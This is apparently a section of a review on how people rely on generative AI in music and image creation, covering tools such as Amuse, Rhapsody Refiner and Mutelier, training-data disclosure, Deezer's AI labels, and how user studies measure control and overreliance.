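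People who make images have similar trouble changing one thing at a time. In the poster experiment, four of the 24 participants said ChatGPT altered parts of the picture they wanted to keep. HAICo instead turned each request into menus of options, such as whether the cow should be a mascot or a coach. Participants changed at least one default option in about 75% of their refinements, so they weren't just accepting the defaults. Four complained that the new picture didn't always follow their choices.

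### Generating chords instead of songs

Services such as Suno and Udio can generate a complete song from a prompt and lyrics. Other tools supply parts, and the musician decides where each one belongs. In *AMUSE* (Kim, Lee and Donahue, 2025), eight songwriters explained their preferences in interviews. One liked short suggestions because "you have control over how and where to use" them. Another said that generating a whole track "takes the joy of songwriting from me".

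Amuse turns a picture, text or recording into chords. GPT-4o proposes chord progressions, and a smaller model trained on human-written ones filters out those that seem unrealistic. In a listening test, people found the filtered chords more pleasant and natural than GPT-4o's unfiltered ones. Filtering removes some weak output before the user has to judge it, but it may also discard an unusual progression that a songwriter would have liked.

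Ten songwriters each wrote two short choruses, one with Aria alone and one with both Aria and Amuse. Aria is a commercial assistant that suggests melodies and chords to fit what the user has already written. The songwriters felt more in control with both tools than with Aria alone (5.8 versus 4.4 out of 7), but rated the choruses about equally good.

In the same experiment, people accepted 71% of Aria's suggestions when they had only Aria and 87% when they also had Amuse, though the difference could be due to chance. Nobody judged which suggestions were worth accepting, so neither figure measures overreliance. Because Aria also supplies parts of songs, the comparison doesn't show how people would use a tool that generates whole songs.

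A chorus assembled from generated parts may contain as much generated material as one made from a single prompt, although the songwriter makes more decisions. One songwriter, for example, built an entire chord progression from Amuse's suggestions, then generated melodies with Aria and edited them.

Amuse also shows the keywords it has taken from a picture or text, and users can edit them. Because the keywords were visible, one participant noticed that "unexpected" was producing strange chords and removed it.

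### Starting from the musician's own phrase

Some tools produce nothing until the musician has written something. Rhapsody Refiner takes a phrase the user has composed, hides some of its notes and uses an AI model to fill the gaps. Users can generate many variations of one phrase and can choose, for example, to vary only the pitch. Composing first resembles the cognitive forcing function in which people answer before they see the AI's answer, except that here the AI's output depends on what the user wrote.

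In *Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation*, Krol, Llano and McCormack (2025) gave eight practicing musicians a deep learning tool that generates musical variations. Each musician used it for four weeks to compose a song. They rarely kept a whole variation, but listened for good moments and developed these themselves. One said the tool was "only as good as you are". Participants often said they felt in control of the process, but they disagreed about who owned the result, and one gave the software 10% of the credit.

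Most of the musicians thought they couldn't become over-reliant on the tool because it never produced a finished song. That is plausible, but the only evidence is their own opinion. Krol and colleagues recruited them through people the lab already knew, and no one assessed whether the ideas the musicians kept were good or original.

The protection may also depend on the tool's weaknesses. If a better model returned eight polished bars every time, a musician in a hurry might paste them in. One participant didn't want such a tool because the song would no longer feel entirely theirs, but another musician might welcome it. The researchers also expect novices to get less from Rhapsody Refiner because novices are less skilled at turning a promising moment into a song.

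Having to supply a phrase can make people too attached to it. One participant was less open to the tool's ideas when working on a song they had already written, and thought the tool would be more useful at the start of writing a song. If some of the rejected ideas would have improved the song, this was underreliance.

### Editing the AI's plan for a piece

A music model has to turn a vague request into particular notes. In *Who Decides How Knowing Becomes Doing?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a conservatory student asked an ordinary prompt-based tool for a piano phrase that was "gentle but slightly unstable", and it kept giving her plain broken chords in C major.

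The music tool Mutelier showed one user the steps for turning her words into music, which included adding a tense note and then resolving it. She deleted the resolving step, and the next version kept the tension. Mutelier also warns users when the music is drifting toward common defaults, such as 4/4 time, and offers alternatives.

The experiment's 180 participants were 60 beginners, 60 people with one to ten years of composing experience, and 60 with more than ten. Everyone used three versions of the tool for two weeks each, in varying order. One hid the AI's reasoning, one displayed it, and the third, Mutelier, made it editable. All three used GPT-4o.

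Mutelier had the highest average ratings on questions about disputing the AI's interpretation, steering the process and protecting unusual ideas. Average ratings were lower when people could only read the AI's reasoning, and lowest when it was hidden. Experienced composers gave lower ratings than the other participants. The paper shows the averages only in a chart and reports no significance tests.

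The questionnaire also favored Mutelier. Participants rated the statement "I could see how the system interpreted my intentions", which they could hardly agree with when the tool hid its reasoning. High ratings therefore partly confirm that Mutelier has the features it was designed to have. The software recorded every edit, but the paper describes selected cases instead of reporting how often an edit improved the music. The paper also describes one interviewee inconsistently, as a conservatory professor in one place and a composer for government celebrations in another.

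Still, the interviews describe a clear case of overreliance in music. A beginner asked the ordinary tool for something bright with unusual colors and kept getting piano in C major. After a few tries, he decided that this might be what "bright" meant and stopped asking for other instruments. A visible step reading "bright: piano, C major" would have shown him that the tool had made a choice he could question.

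Reading the steps didn't always let people correct them. A songwriter who wanted seven beats to the bar could see the tool changing them to four, but couldn't stop it until he had the editable version. Even then, edits didn't always work. When a musician told Mutelier to keep the sliding notes of Cantonese opera, the next version only partly followed the instruction.

### Training data and labels

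Disclosing a model's training data can help people decide whether to use a tool at all. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of this data, according to *Towards Responsible AI Music* (de Berardinis, Porcaro and colleagues, 2025). A summary could also show where a tool is likely to be weak. For example, if a music model were trained on two million pop songs and forty ghazals, a user would have good reason to doubt the quality of its ghazals.

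A summary can't show whether a particular track copies a particular song. Users would need to know which works influenced the track. Suppose a tool listed the five training songs most similar to each output. A composer could listen to all five in about 20 minutes, which is much cheaper than hiring a musicologist, but she would still miss any similar song that wasn't on the list. De Berardinis and colleagues describe tracing a model's musical ideas to their sources as a challenge. They argue for disclosure and attribution but did not test whether either changes what users accept.

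Labels on AI-made work mainly serve the audience. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026). Deezer labels these tracks, excludes them from its recommendations and lets listeners filter them out. The person who generated a track already knows AI made it, and the label doesn't show whether the melody is dull or copied.

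Fully AI-generated tracks make up only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, but this doesn't show that Deezer's AI labels deter listeners. Deezer also doesn't recommend the tracks, and many may attract few listeners anyway. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent.

A label can still affect what someone makes. A musician who expects it to lose her listeners may write more of the song herself, whether or not the generated version was good enough. Labels also help people who use someone else's output in their own work. A film editor choosing background music from a library might check a track more closely for copied melodies if it was labeled as AI-generated.

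### Feeling in control and rejecting weak work

*Expressive Communication* (2021) observed that many studies of controls for generative models focused on the creator's experience, such as control, ownership and engagement. Much of the later research does the same. For example, *Novice Users' Evaluation of Two Multi-track Music Machines for AI-Assisted Music Composition* (2026) had 98 participants, far more than most music studies, and measured usability, user experience and acceptance of the technology.

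Those are worth measuring, especially for people who make music for pleasure, but they can improve while people's judgment stays the same. Suppose a panel of musicians sorts 20 generated clips into ten that suit a film scene and ten that don't. With a basic tool, a user keeps seven good clips and four weak ones. With a tool that has more controls, she keeps nine good clips and six weak ones. She makes 13 right decisions out of 20 with either tool, but she feels more involved with the second, so a questionnaire would probably record an improvement.

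A more direct test would plant known flaws in the output, such as a melody copied from an existing song, a piano in what should be a marimba solo, or a set of portraits of surgeons that shows only men. Researchers could then count how often people with and without a given feature keep, repair or reject each flawed piece. They would also need to include output without flaws and count how often people redo it unnecessarily.

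Participants should write down their aim before they start, because people often change it to fit what the AI produces. One songwriter in the Amuse experiment set out to write about nostalgia for playing cards at a childhood camp, but after following Aria's suggestions he ended up with an epic heavy metal song and was happy with it. That is a success for someone exploring ideas, but it would be overreliance if a client had asked for nostalgia, even though his satisfaction rating would be the same.
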